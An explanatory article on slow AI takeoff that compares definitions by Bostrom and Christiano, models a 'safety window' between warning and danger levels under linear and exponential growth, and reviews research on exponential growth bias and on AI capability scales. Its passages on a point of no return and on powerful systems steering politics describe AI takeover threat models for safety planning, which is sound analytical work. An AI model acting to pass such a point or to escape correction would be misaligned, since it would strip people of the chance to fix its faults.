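# Slow AI takeoff: growth models and the time to notice and fix safety problems

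## What slow takeoff means and why it is thought to give time

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. In the broad sense, a takeoff is slow if it is gradual enough that weaker systems change the world greatly before the strongest ones arrive. In a fast takeoff, the strongest systems arrive before weaker ones have changed much. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about which to expect. Many think a slow takeoff would be safer, because people would have time to find and fix faults in AI systems while the systems were still too weak to do irreparable harm.

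The time available to notice and fix safety problems depends on how AI capability grows. Growth is linear if it adds the same amount every year, and exponential if it adds the same percentage every year, so that the yearly amount keeps rising. It is faster than exponential if the yearly percentage also rises. The three differ in doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. If a quantity grows linearly and first doubles in four years, the next doubling takes eight years and the one after takes sixteen. If it grows exponentially, every doubling takes four years. If it grows faster than exponentially, each doubling takes less time than the last. The word "slow" does not specify which of these curves is meant, as its two best-known definitions show.

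### Bostrom's definition and Christiano's

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The clock starts at human-level machine intelligence and stops when machines are radically superintelligent. Bostrom modelled the process with a short equation, given in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter:

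rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given gain in intelligence takes. If both stay constant, intelligence grows linearly. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, and if recalcitrance also falls, growth is faster than exponential. Any of these kinds of growth can take thirty years or thirty minutes, depending on the numbers, so a takeoff can be slow in Bostrom's sense whatever the shape of its curve. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

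Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on the economy in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output (everything the world produces in a year) doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In the same way, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. A doubling in T years corresponds to average growth of 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

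| Doubling time of world output | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A world that passes the test and goes on to a one-year doubling speeds up from about 19% growth a year to 100%. Exponential growth can't do this because its percentage rate is constant, so output that doubles every four years would keep doubling every four years. Linear growth can't either, because each doubling takes longer than the last. Christiano's slow takeoff is therefore faster than exponential, at least in output. The test sets the order of the two doublings but not the length of the gap between them. It still implies at least four years of growth averaging 19% a year, which would be hard to overlook, before the one-year doubling begins.

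The two definitions can class the same takeoff differently. A six-year takeoff that included a four-year doubling of output would be slow for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom. Later writers mostly use "slow" in roughly Christiano's sense. In *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, describes even the "slow" view as a super-exponential feedback loop that transforms the world within years. Others don't define takeoff by output. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimates that this would take about three years, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which describes such a takeoff as continuous but still very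 steep.

### Has output ever jumped without a slower doubling first?

Anyone can apply Christiano's test to past economic growth. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies it to estimates of gross world product, most compiled by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, the researchers checked how long output had taken to double and whether it had previously doubled in at most four times that long.

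They found two exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, but had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, with no earlier recorded doubling in 24,000 years or less. The second case rests on very little data. Before it, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, a third of the growth needed to double, which suggests that a full doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The doubling in the 300 years after 1300 narrowly fails to qualify as a third exception, because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, though not in the 1,200 years ending in 1300.

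By this test, every acceleration of the world economy in about the last five thousand years has been slow, including the Industrial Revolution. That is a fair reason to expect the same of AI, but not a strong one, because the earlier exception coincides with the beginning of agriculture. Agriculture changed how the whole economy worked, and people who expect an AI takeoff expect a change of that kind.

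### Output can jump late

A more basic objection is that world output may be the wrong thing to watch. Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but after different delays and perhaps through different capabilities. Before AI can speed up the world economy, companies must design products, build factories and get past incumbents and regulators, and the AI must cost less than the workers it replaces. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be useless for speeding up the economy but might be enough to steer a political faction. States might also hoard their best systems, so that little of the technology reaches the market.

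Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and others could do little to reverse this. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and its growth picked up only around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on this analogy. That caution is sensible because it is unclear what in the colonial story corresponds to a failure of AI safety.

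Total output can jump late even if AI output grows at a steady rate. Suppose people produce 100 units of output every year, while AI produces 0.2 units at first and quadruples its output every year. World output starts at 100.2 and rises to 100.8, 103.2, 112.8, 151.2 and 304.8 over the next five years. It grows by less than 1% in the first year and by only 51% over the first four, then more than doubles in the fifth. By Christiano's test, this steady AI growth is a fast takeoff. The example assumes that AI output adds to human output without changing it. If people and AI systems made each other more productive, growth would show up in the total earlier.

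According to Kokotajlo, Christiano replied that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before substantially better versions exist. Kokotajlo was not persuaded, and proposed defining slow takeoff by the conditions that make it matter: smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, the leading systems differ from one another, many people worry about the risk, progress is spread over many projects, and the world is already changing fast and strangely. He admitted that this definition has no precise test, but it centres on small early failures, which he called warning shots. That focus seems right for judging how long people have to fix a problem, because an AI system becomes dangerous through what it can do, and economic output reflects that only after companies have put the system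 to work.

### Slow does not mean late

How long a takeoff lasts is separate from when it starts, which people in the field call "timelines", but "slow takeoff" also suggests that powerful AI is a long way off. The LessWrong post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* attributes the confusion partly to Christiano, who popularized the term, expecting both a smoother takeoff and longer timelines. The post argues that a smooth takeoff may well reach its end sooner than a sharp one, because if weaker systems are useful, developers use them to build the next ones and progress speeds up early. In a sharp takeoff, nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. The post favors the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

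A late, smooth takeoff can also be short. A commenter on the post imagined that early transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33 computing operations to train, and superintelligent AI 10^34. Developers might need many years to afford the first, and then reach the second within a year just by continuing to scale up.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that an early, slow takeoff is the safest combination. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability). It concedes that a late start with an equally slow takeoff would be better still, but argues that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely. It also argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments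 can respond to something they have seen. One reader objected that takeoff speed is mostly a property of the technology, so no company can simply choose a slow one.

### The safety window

A slow takeoff is supposed to provide time between the first sign of a problem and the disaster. A village behind an earth levee has this kind of time when the river rises slowly. When the water reaches three metres, it begins to seep through a weak spot and wets the ground behind the levee. If nobody mends the weak spot, it gives way at five metres and the village floods. The villagers have as long to mend it as the river takes to rise from three metres to five.

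Suppose a river has a **warning level** of three metres and a **danger level** of five. The **safety window** is the time it takes to rise from one to the other, which is twenty hours if the river rises ten centimetres an hour. For AI, the warning level is the capability at which a safety problem first becomes visible in a form that is not yet catastrophic, and the danger level is the capability at which the same problem, if unfixed, could cause a catastrophe.

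The villagers cannot use all of this time for repairs. Suppose six hours pass before anyone who can order repairs learns what the wet ground means. This **detection lag** is the time from a problem's first visible sign to its recognition by people able to act. The crew then needs ten hours to pack the weak spot with clay and sandbags. This **correction lag** is the time from recognition until a fix works and is in use. The two lags total sixteen hours, so the village is safe with four hours to spare. If the river rises twenty centimetres an hour, the safety window shrinks to ten hours, and the same levee with the same flaw breaks after the same crew has worked for four hours. People have time to fix a problem if the safety window is longer than the detection lag and the correction lag together.

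The two levels are amounts of capability, while the window and the lags are amounts of time, so the length of the window depends on how capability grows between the two levels. If growth accelerates, the window is shorter than the growth rate at the lower level would suggest.

### The argument that slow takeoff is safer

AI companies have built safety strategies on reasoning of this kind. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* recounts that the company once expected AGI to arrive as a single discontinuous moment and now sees it as one point in a series of ever more useful systems. In such a "continuous world", the company holds, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It calls the practice iterative deployment, and it reaffirmed it in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A paper from Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical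 AGI Safety and Security* (2025), likewise assumes that general capabilities will advance without large jumps, so that developers can test their safety methods as they go and need not prepare at once for arbitrarily capable systems. Taken apart, the argument has four premises:

1. Weaker systems show the problems of stronger ones, in a milder form.
2. People able to act notice these problems.
3. They can fix the problems before AI reaches the danger level.
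4. The fixes carry over to stronger systems.

If all four hold for a problem, a working fix is in place by the time a system could cause a catastrophe through it.

The first premise is that a safety problem will appear in a milder form before it becomes severe. This fails if capabilities leap past the range in which the milder form would have appeared. The DeepMind paper's argument allows for sudden gains if they are rare, confined to narrow abilities, and too small to take a model from almost always failing at a task to doing it reliably in one step.

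The second premise concerns the detection lag. Warning signs help only if someone checks for them, and how often they must check depends on how fast AI capabilities are advancing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

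The speed of takeoff matters most plainly for the third premise, which involves the correction lag. Regulation tends to follow events, and governments need time to draft, approve and implement it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI greatly speeds up the pace of change, institutions will have no time for long deliberation and slow trial and error.

The fourth premise, that safety fixes will keep working as AI becomes more capable, is easy to overlook. A fix that works on a weaker system may fail on a stronger one. Some proponents expect developers to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, so that no single fix has to work across a large increase in capability.

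A takeoff that lasts more months directly affects only the second and third premises. The first and fourth depend on how closely each system resembles the one before it, and a takeoff can be gradual in that respect and still be over quickly. The DeepMind paper assumes that capability rises smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. It explicitly makes no such assumption about calendar time, because AI systems that do research could make those inputs grow very fast. In that case, the paper concludes, AI would have to speed up the safety work as well.

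## Fixed yearly gains and constant-percentage gains: the window under each

AI capability may grow by a fixed amount each year or by a constant percentage, and each kind of growth has its own formula for the safety window. The river behind the levee rose by a fixed ten centimetres an hour, so the villagers could find their window by dividing two metres by that rate. If the river had risen by a constant percentage every hour, this division would have given the wrong answer.

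### The two formulas

Let C be the capability of the most advanced AI systems on some numerical scale, and t the time in years from now. C₀ is today's capability, W is the warning level and D is the danger level. The scale is invented, and changing it can make the same progress look linear or exponential.

Under linear growth, capability rises by a fixed number of units a year, k:

C = C₀ + kt

Setting C equal to W and solving for t shows that capability reaches the warning level after (W − C₀)/k years. It reaches the danger level after (D − C₀)/k years. Subtracting the earlier time from the later one gives the window, and C₀ cancels out:

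**linear window = (D − W)/k**

Under exponential growth, capability follows a different equation:

C = C₀ · e^(rt)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and r is the continuous growth rate. If capability grows by a fraction g each year, then r = ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm, the operation that undoes raising e to a power. Growth of 50% a year therefore means r = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Capability reaches the warning level after ln(W/C₀)/r years and the danger level after ln(D/C₀)/r years. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so C₀ cancels again:

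**exponential window = ln(D/W)/r**

The length of the window depends on the difference between the two capability levels under linear growth, and on their ratio under exponential growth. Under exponential growth, a rise from 50 to 100 takes as long as a rise from 500 to 1,000, because both are doublings. Under linear growth, the larger rise takes ten times as long. In both cases, today's capability affects when the window opens but not how long it lasts.

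The exponential window is easiest to think of in doublings. The doubling time is ln 2/r, so if the danger level is four times the warning level, the window is two doubling times. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, recommend estimating the doubling time with the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the yearly percentage. At 9% a year the rule gives eight years, almost exactly right. It is less accurate for rapid growth. At 50% a year it gives 1.4 years, while the true doubling time is 1.7.

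### Two curves with the same first-year gain

Suppose capability starts at 10, and a safety problem becomes visible at 50 and could cause a catastrophe at 100. One curve rises by 5 units every year. The other rises by 50% every year, which is also 5 units in the first year.

| Years from now | Linear (5 units a year) | Exponential (50% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 22.5 |
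| 3 | 25 | 33.8 |
| 4 | 30 | 50.6 |
| 5 | 35 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 40 | 113.9 |

After two years the curves are still close enough that they would be hard to tell apart with rough measurements, but they then separate quickly. Linear capability reaches the warning level after 8 years and the danger level after 18, which leaves a window of 10 years. Exponential capability reaches the warning level after just under 4 years and the danger level after 5.7, which leaves 1.7 years.

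Suppose people need two years to get from the first visible sign to a working fix, including both the detection lag and the correction lag. (Two years is only an illustration, as real lags differ from problem to problem.) Under linear growth, capability has risen from 50 to 60 by the time the fix is ready, and eight years remain before it reaches the danger level. Under exponential growth, capability has risen to 112.5 by then, and it passed the danger level about three and a half months earlier.

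The same reasoning shows how early a warning has to come. If the two lags add up to L years, capability at the end of them is W + kL on the linear curve and W · e^(rL) on the exponential one. The fix is in time only if that figure is below D. The warning level must therefore be lower than D − kL under linear growth, and lower than D · e^(−rL) under exponential growth:

| Total lag | Warning must come below this level: linear | Exponential |
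|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95 | 67 |
| 2 years | 90 | 44 |
| 3 years | 85 | 30 |
| 4 years | 80 | 20 |
| 5 years | 75 | 13 |

Each extra year of lag lowers the limit by 5 units on the linear curve and by a third on the exponential curve. If the total lag is longer than 5.7 years, the exponential limit falls below 10, today's capability level. Any future warning would then come too late, and people would have to start work on the problem before they saw any sign of it.

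### The same start and the same finish

The difference between the 10-year and 1.7-year windows depends heavily on how the example sets the two growth rates. The curves share only their first-year gain, so the exponential one is much faster overall and reaches the danger level more than twelve years sooner. This extra speed accounts for part of the difference, which would be smaller if both curves took equally long to reach that level.

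A forecaster might have a date in mind for the danger level and be unsure only about the path. To isolate the effect of the path, let both curves go from 10 to 100 in six years. The linear curve must then add 15 units a year, and the exponential curve must grow by about 47% a year. The windows are much closer:

| Warning level | Linear window | Exponential window |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3 years | 4.2 years |
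| 39 | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 50 | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 90 | 0.7 years | 0.3 years |

The window is still shorter under exponential growth at every warning level. The exponential curve lies below the straight line between their shared end points, so it reaches each warning level later, while the date of danger stays the same. The difference between the windows is largest, at 1.6 years, for a warning level of about 39.

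That gap matters only when the lag, the time needed to detect and correct a problem, falls between the two windows. If the lag is two years and the problem appears at 50, people have time to fix it under linear growth but not under exponential growth. If it appears at 20, they have time under both, and if it appears at 90, they have time under neither.

Both curves take six years in total, so the exponential curve's shorter window means a longer period before the warning. Capability takes 4.2 years to climb from 10 to 50 on the exponential curve and 2.7 years on the linear one. Researchers could use the extra time to prepare, but only for problems they had predicted without seeing them.

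### When the straight line is faster

Exponential growth can also be slower than linear growth. Schonger and Sele describe the belief that exponential growth is always very fast as a common misconception. They consider it potentially dangerous because people who hold it may fail to recognize exponential growth in its early stages. New COVID-19 cases, for instance, were few at first and rose slowly.

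Suppose two curves start at 10, with the linear one adding 20 units a year and the exponential one growing by 20% a year. The linear curve reaches a danger level of 100 in 4.5 years, which leaves a window of 2.5 years after it passes a warning level of 50. The exponential curve takes 12.6 years to reach 100, and its window is 3.8 years. Its window is longer because it grows more slowly than the line all the way to the danger level. It gains only 2 units in its first year and is growing by about 18 units a year when it reaches 100. Exponential growth always overtakes linear growth eventually, but here that happens after about 20 years, when both curves are near 420 and long past the danger level.

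Exponential capability grows at rC units a year and linear capability at k, so the exponential curve is faster once C is above k/r. If k/r is below the warning level, the exponential curve is faster throughout the window, so its window is shorter. If k/r is above the danger level, the linear window is shorter. In the first example k/r was about 12, far below the warning level of 50. In this one it is about 110, just above the danger level of 100.

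People therefore learn little about how long they have from hearing that growth is exponential, unless they also know the growth rate. If the danger level is twice the warning level, getting from one to the other takes 7.3 years at 10% growth a year and one year at 100%.

### What an earlier warning buys

Better tests could reveal a problem at a lower level of capability, which would lengthen the window by an amount that depends on the curve. If new tests lowered the warning level from 50 to 40, the window on the linear curve, which adds 5 units a year, would grow from 10 years to 12. The window on the exponential curve, which adds 50% a year, would grow by less than seven months, from 1.7 years to just under 2.3.

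On the linear curve, every unit by which the warning comes earlier adds the same amount of time, 1/k years, or about ten weeks here. On the exponential curve a unit adds roughly 1/(rW) years, which depends on where the warning level already is. At a warning level of 50, one unit adds about 18 days. At 20, where capability is growing more slowly, one unit adds about 45 days. To gain a fixed amount of time on this curve, people must lower the warning level by a fixed proportion. Halving it always adds one doubling time:

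| Warning level | Linear window | Exponential window |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 years | 1.7 years |
| 25 | 15 years | 3.4 years |
| 12.5 | 17.5 years | 5.1 years |

Early warning adds fewer months under exponential growth than under linear growth, but those months matter more when the window is short. With a total lag of two years, the linear window is already long enough, so the two years that early warning adds don't change whether the fix arrives in time. Under exponential growth, the window is too short without early warning, and the extra seven months make it long enough.

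Raising the danger level has a similar effect. Suppose stronger defences meant that a system needed a capability of 200, rather than 100, to cause the same catastrophe. The linear window would grow by 20 years and the exponential one by 1.7 years. NSTA's *exponential growth and doubling time*, an article for science teachers, illustrates the exponential case with a population that doubles every minute and fills its bottle at noon. Spreading into three empty bottles gives it four times as much room, but it fills them all by two minutes past noon.

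Nobody knows the level at which AI becomes dangerous, and overestimating it shortens the window under both kinds of growth. If people believe the level is 100 but it is actually 75, the linear window shrinks from ten years to five, and the exponential window from 1.7 years to one. The exponential window loses only about eight months, but the year that remains may be too short for any fix.

### Why so much of the distance falls in the last doubling

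Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, used an old French riddle to show how little time people have to react to a problem that grows exponentially. A water lily in a pond doubles in size every day and would cover the whole pond in 30 days, choking the other life in it. The owner decides not to cut it back until it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29 and leaves one day to save the pond.

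A quantity that doubles to D starts that doubling at D/2, so the last doubling accounts for half of the growth from zero to D, and the last two account for three-quarters. A lily that doubles in area every day and fills a pond on day 30 covers about 0.1% of the pond on day 20, about 3% on day 25, and half on day 29, when the owner has one day left to act. If it spread by an equal area each day, it would cover half the pond on day 15, and the owner would have 15 days to act.

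The NSTA article adds to the riddle the question of when the people who cared about the pond noticed that something was wrong, which nobody can answer exactly. The delay before they notice is the detection lag, and a long one can be fatal. If cutting back the lily takes five days, the owner must begin by day 25, when 97% of the water is still clear. Anyone who judges the danger by how much of the pond the lily covers will think it is far too early to start.

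The AI capability example follows the same pattern as the lily, though with fewer doublings because it starts at 10. Under exponential growth, capability takes 5.7 years to rise the 90 units from today's level to the danger level, and 50 of those units come in the last doubling, which takes 1.7 years. Halfway through the 5.7 years, capability has reached only about 32, having covered less than a quarter of the distance to the danger level.

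### Exponential growth bias

People tend to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become, often because they extend it in a nearly straight line. Psychologists and economists call this exponential growth bias, and it can make a safety window look longer than it is. Suppose capability grows by 50% a year and has just reached the warning level of 50. It was 33.3 a year ago, so it has gained 16.7 units in the past year. Anyone who expects the same gain every year will predict that capability will take three years to reach 100, but it will take only 1.7. They will expect capability to be at 83 after two years, when a fix might be ready, but it will be at 112.5.

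Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measured the bias in a nationally representative sample of 569 American adults. One question described an asset that starts at $100 and grows by 10% each period. Participants had to say how much a second asset, which does not grow, must be worth to equal the first after 20 periods. The right answer is $673. Someone who adds $10 each period and forgets the growth on earlier gains will answer $300. Participants had a week, could use a calculator or ask a friend, and earned up to 80 cents a question for accuracy.

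From ten such questions the researchers estimated each person's accuracy, α. In their model, people see a dollar that grows at rate i for T periods as if it became

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

dollars, so only a fraction α of the growth compounds. A person with α = 1 sees exponential growth correctly, and a person with α = 0 sees a straight line. The median was 0.53, which on the $100 question corresponds to an answer of about $375. A third of the participants (184 of 561) had an α of zero, and only 4% were right. The researchers also showed some participants a graph of how $100 grows, and it made no difference to their accuracy. The stakes were small, however, and some people might take more care over a real decision.

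In the earlier example, capability starts at 10 and grows by 50% a year. Under the model, a person with α = 0 would expect it to gain 5 units every year. This is the linear curve, with 18 years to the danger level and a window of 10 years. A person with the median accuracy would expect 8.8 years to the danger level and a window of about 3.25 years, nearly twice the true one.

An earlier paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978), described the error differently. It reported that people continued a series as though it grew exponentially, but with far too small an exponent, typically less than a fifth of the true one. As the title states, showing people more of the series did not help. People who judged AI this way would typically expect a window more than five times as long as the real one. Levy and Tasoff object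 that, under this description, people should go wrong even over a single period, before anything has compounded, yet three-quarters of their own sample got a single period exactly right. In both accounts people underestimate exponential growth, but the accounts differ on how much.

#### Growth that people are living through

The participants in these experiments had no particular reason to care about the quantities, but Americans in March 2020 had a strong reason to follow the growth of COVID-19. That month, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked online participants how many cases the United States had had on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). On average, their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. The guesses formed nearly a straight line and understated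 the growth by 45.7%.

In another of their studies, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Those who had to estimate in three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than those who answered at once. They were also more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown. A short reminder that the virus spreads faster each day had a similar effect in a separate group. So people can correct the bias, at least when the subject matters to them, and doing so affects what they are willing to do. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) connects the bias with society's failure to react in time to pandemics and climate change.

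The way a chart is drawn also affects how well people predict exponential growth. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The vertical axis ran either to 1,000 cases, which suited the data, or to 10,000, leaving room for a worse outbreak. On a linear axis, the volunteers underestimated most when it ran to 10,000, because the early growth looked almost flat. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the number by the same amount, their estimates were better overall and the range of the axis made no difference. A linear chart of AI capability with room for the danger level would also look almost flat at first.

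#### Confidence in wrong estimates

In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2017) tested whether people who are bad at estimating exponential growth realize that they need help. They asked 96 students questions about growing assets, offered up to $25 for an accurate answer, and asked how much the students would pay to receive the correct answer instead. Students who worked without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth at least $13.67 to them, but they offered an average of $5.70. By this measure, 86% of the students were overconfident, and the least accurate tended to be the most overconfident. The students also offered an average of $4.59 to use a spreadsheet, which did not significantly improve their answers.

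Knowing about the bias is not enough either. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities about an imaginary epidemic. Most of the students believed that the others would underestimate its growth, but most of those asked to predict the number of cases then underestimated it themselves.

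#### Asking for a time instead of an amount

The same experiment comes closest to the problem of judging a safety window. The epidemic began with 974 cases and grew by 26% a day, or doubled every three days, so it would reach about a million cases in 30 days. Some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long the epidemic would take to reach a million. Half of each group received the daily percentage and half the doubling time. None were supposed to use a calculator.

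| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given the percentage | Median answer, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 30 |

When asked for the number of cases, 90% of the students given the percentage guessed too low, as did 67% of those given the doubling time. Their median answer for the number of days was exactly right, at 30. This might have been luck, since 30 is a natural guess, but the students did nearly as well with a slower epidemic that took about 80 days to reach a million cases. The median answers there were 90 days with the percentage and 80 with the doubling time. Individual answers varied a good deal, though. In the faster epidemic, 42% of the students given the percentage thought they had longer than 30 days, compared with 21% of those given the doubling time.

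The form of the question also affected how students judged measures that would slow the epidemic's growth from 26% a day to 9%. The measures would prevent about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median estimate was 8,600 among students shown growth as a percentage and 82,000 among those shown it as a doubling time. Many students estimated fewer prevented cases than the difference between their own predictions for the two growth rates. When asked how long the measures would delay the millionth case, students gave median answers of 60 days with the percentage and 50 with the doubling time, and the correct answer was about 50.

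Planning for AI safety involves both kinds of question. People are likely to guess too low when they estimate an amount, such as how capable AI will be in two years, when a fix is ready. They may do fairly well at estimating a time, such as how long AI will take to reach the danger level, if they know the doubling time. But the students had an easier task than anyone planning for AI, because the experimenters told them the growth rate and the exact threshold.

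## How the unit of capability decides what looks linear or exponential

The students in the epidemic experiment could count cases, but AI capability has no natural unit. Anyone who plots its growth must choose a scale, and that choice can determine whether the growth looks linear or exponential. Similarly, if a siren's power multiplies by ten every minute, it grows exponentially in watts but rises by a steady ten decibels a minute, because the decibel scale is logarithmic.

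The two best-known scales of general AI capability differ in much the same way. One is the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The other is a capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number.

### How a time horizon is estimated

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from a few seconds of human work, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, to eight hours or more. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the times of the successful attempts. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times.

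AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. For each system, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the record of successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero, so the system has a 50% chance of success.

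Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86. The curve gives it an 88% chance of success on a six-minute task, 80% on a twelve-minute task and 12% on a ten-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore twelve minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works alone. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always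 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How a capabilities index is built

A capability index can be built from benchmark scores alone, without measuring how long tasks take humans. But no single benchmark covers a long period, because older systems score zero on tests that challenge today's best systems, and new systems all get nearly full marks on tests that suited the older ones. The research organization Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams.

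Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version, which rests on one equation:

expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Nobody knows these values in advance, so a computer adjusts them all together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Systems scored on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two, so the method can compare systems that were never scored on the same benchmark.

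Only the difference between C and D enters the equation, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any predicted score. The scale's zero and the size of its unit are both arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, which gave GPT-5 a score of 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes GPT-5 at 150 and an earlier system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. The increase from Sonnet to GPT-5 is 15% on the new scale, but it was 35% or 46% on the old one, depending on the version of Sonnet. Percentage growth in an index is therefore meaningless, and so is an exponential window calculated from index points, because that formula uses the ratio of two levels. Ratios of hours are meaningful because hours have a true zero.

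Differences between index scores are more meaningful, and Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But the size of those differences depends on the equation's assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, stretched or shifted. A different curve could change the gaps between systems without changing their ranking.

### One scale behaves like the logarithm of the other

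The two equations have the same form, with log h in the place of C and log t in the place of D. If they describe the same underlying ability, adding a fixed number of index points should multiply the time horizon by a fixed factor. Ho and colleagues checked this against METR's measurements and found a good fit:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

On their scale, the best systems were gaining 0.55 units a year. Under the formula, that steady gain multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, which means it doubles about every four months. On the newer ECI scale, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about five points when the index was launched.

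Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found the same relation with a different method. They estimated the difficulty of tasks only from which AI systems solved them, then compared the results with human completion times. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to tasks that took people about 2.26 times as long.

With invented figures, suppose an index stands at 100 when the horizon is one hour. The index gains 15 points a year, and every five points double the horizon:

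| Years from now | Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 115 | 8 hours |
| 2 | 130 | 64 hours |
| 3 | 145 | 512 hours |

The index column is linear and the horizon column is exponential, although both describe the same systems.

The difficulty of tasks for AI may not keep rising in step with the logarithm of the time they take people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming this relation. It nearly held over most of the range, but tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and the relation could change again for longer ones.

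The link between linear growth in a capability index and exponential growth in time horizon must eventually break down if AI becomes able to do everything human experts can. Kwa and colleagues point out that such a system would have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. The horizon would therefore have to grow faster than exponentially before that point, even if the index kept rising by the same number of points each year.

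### Relabelling the scale moves no dates

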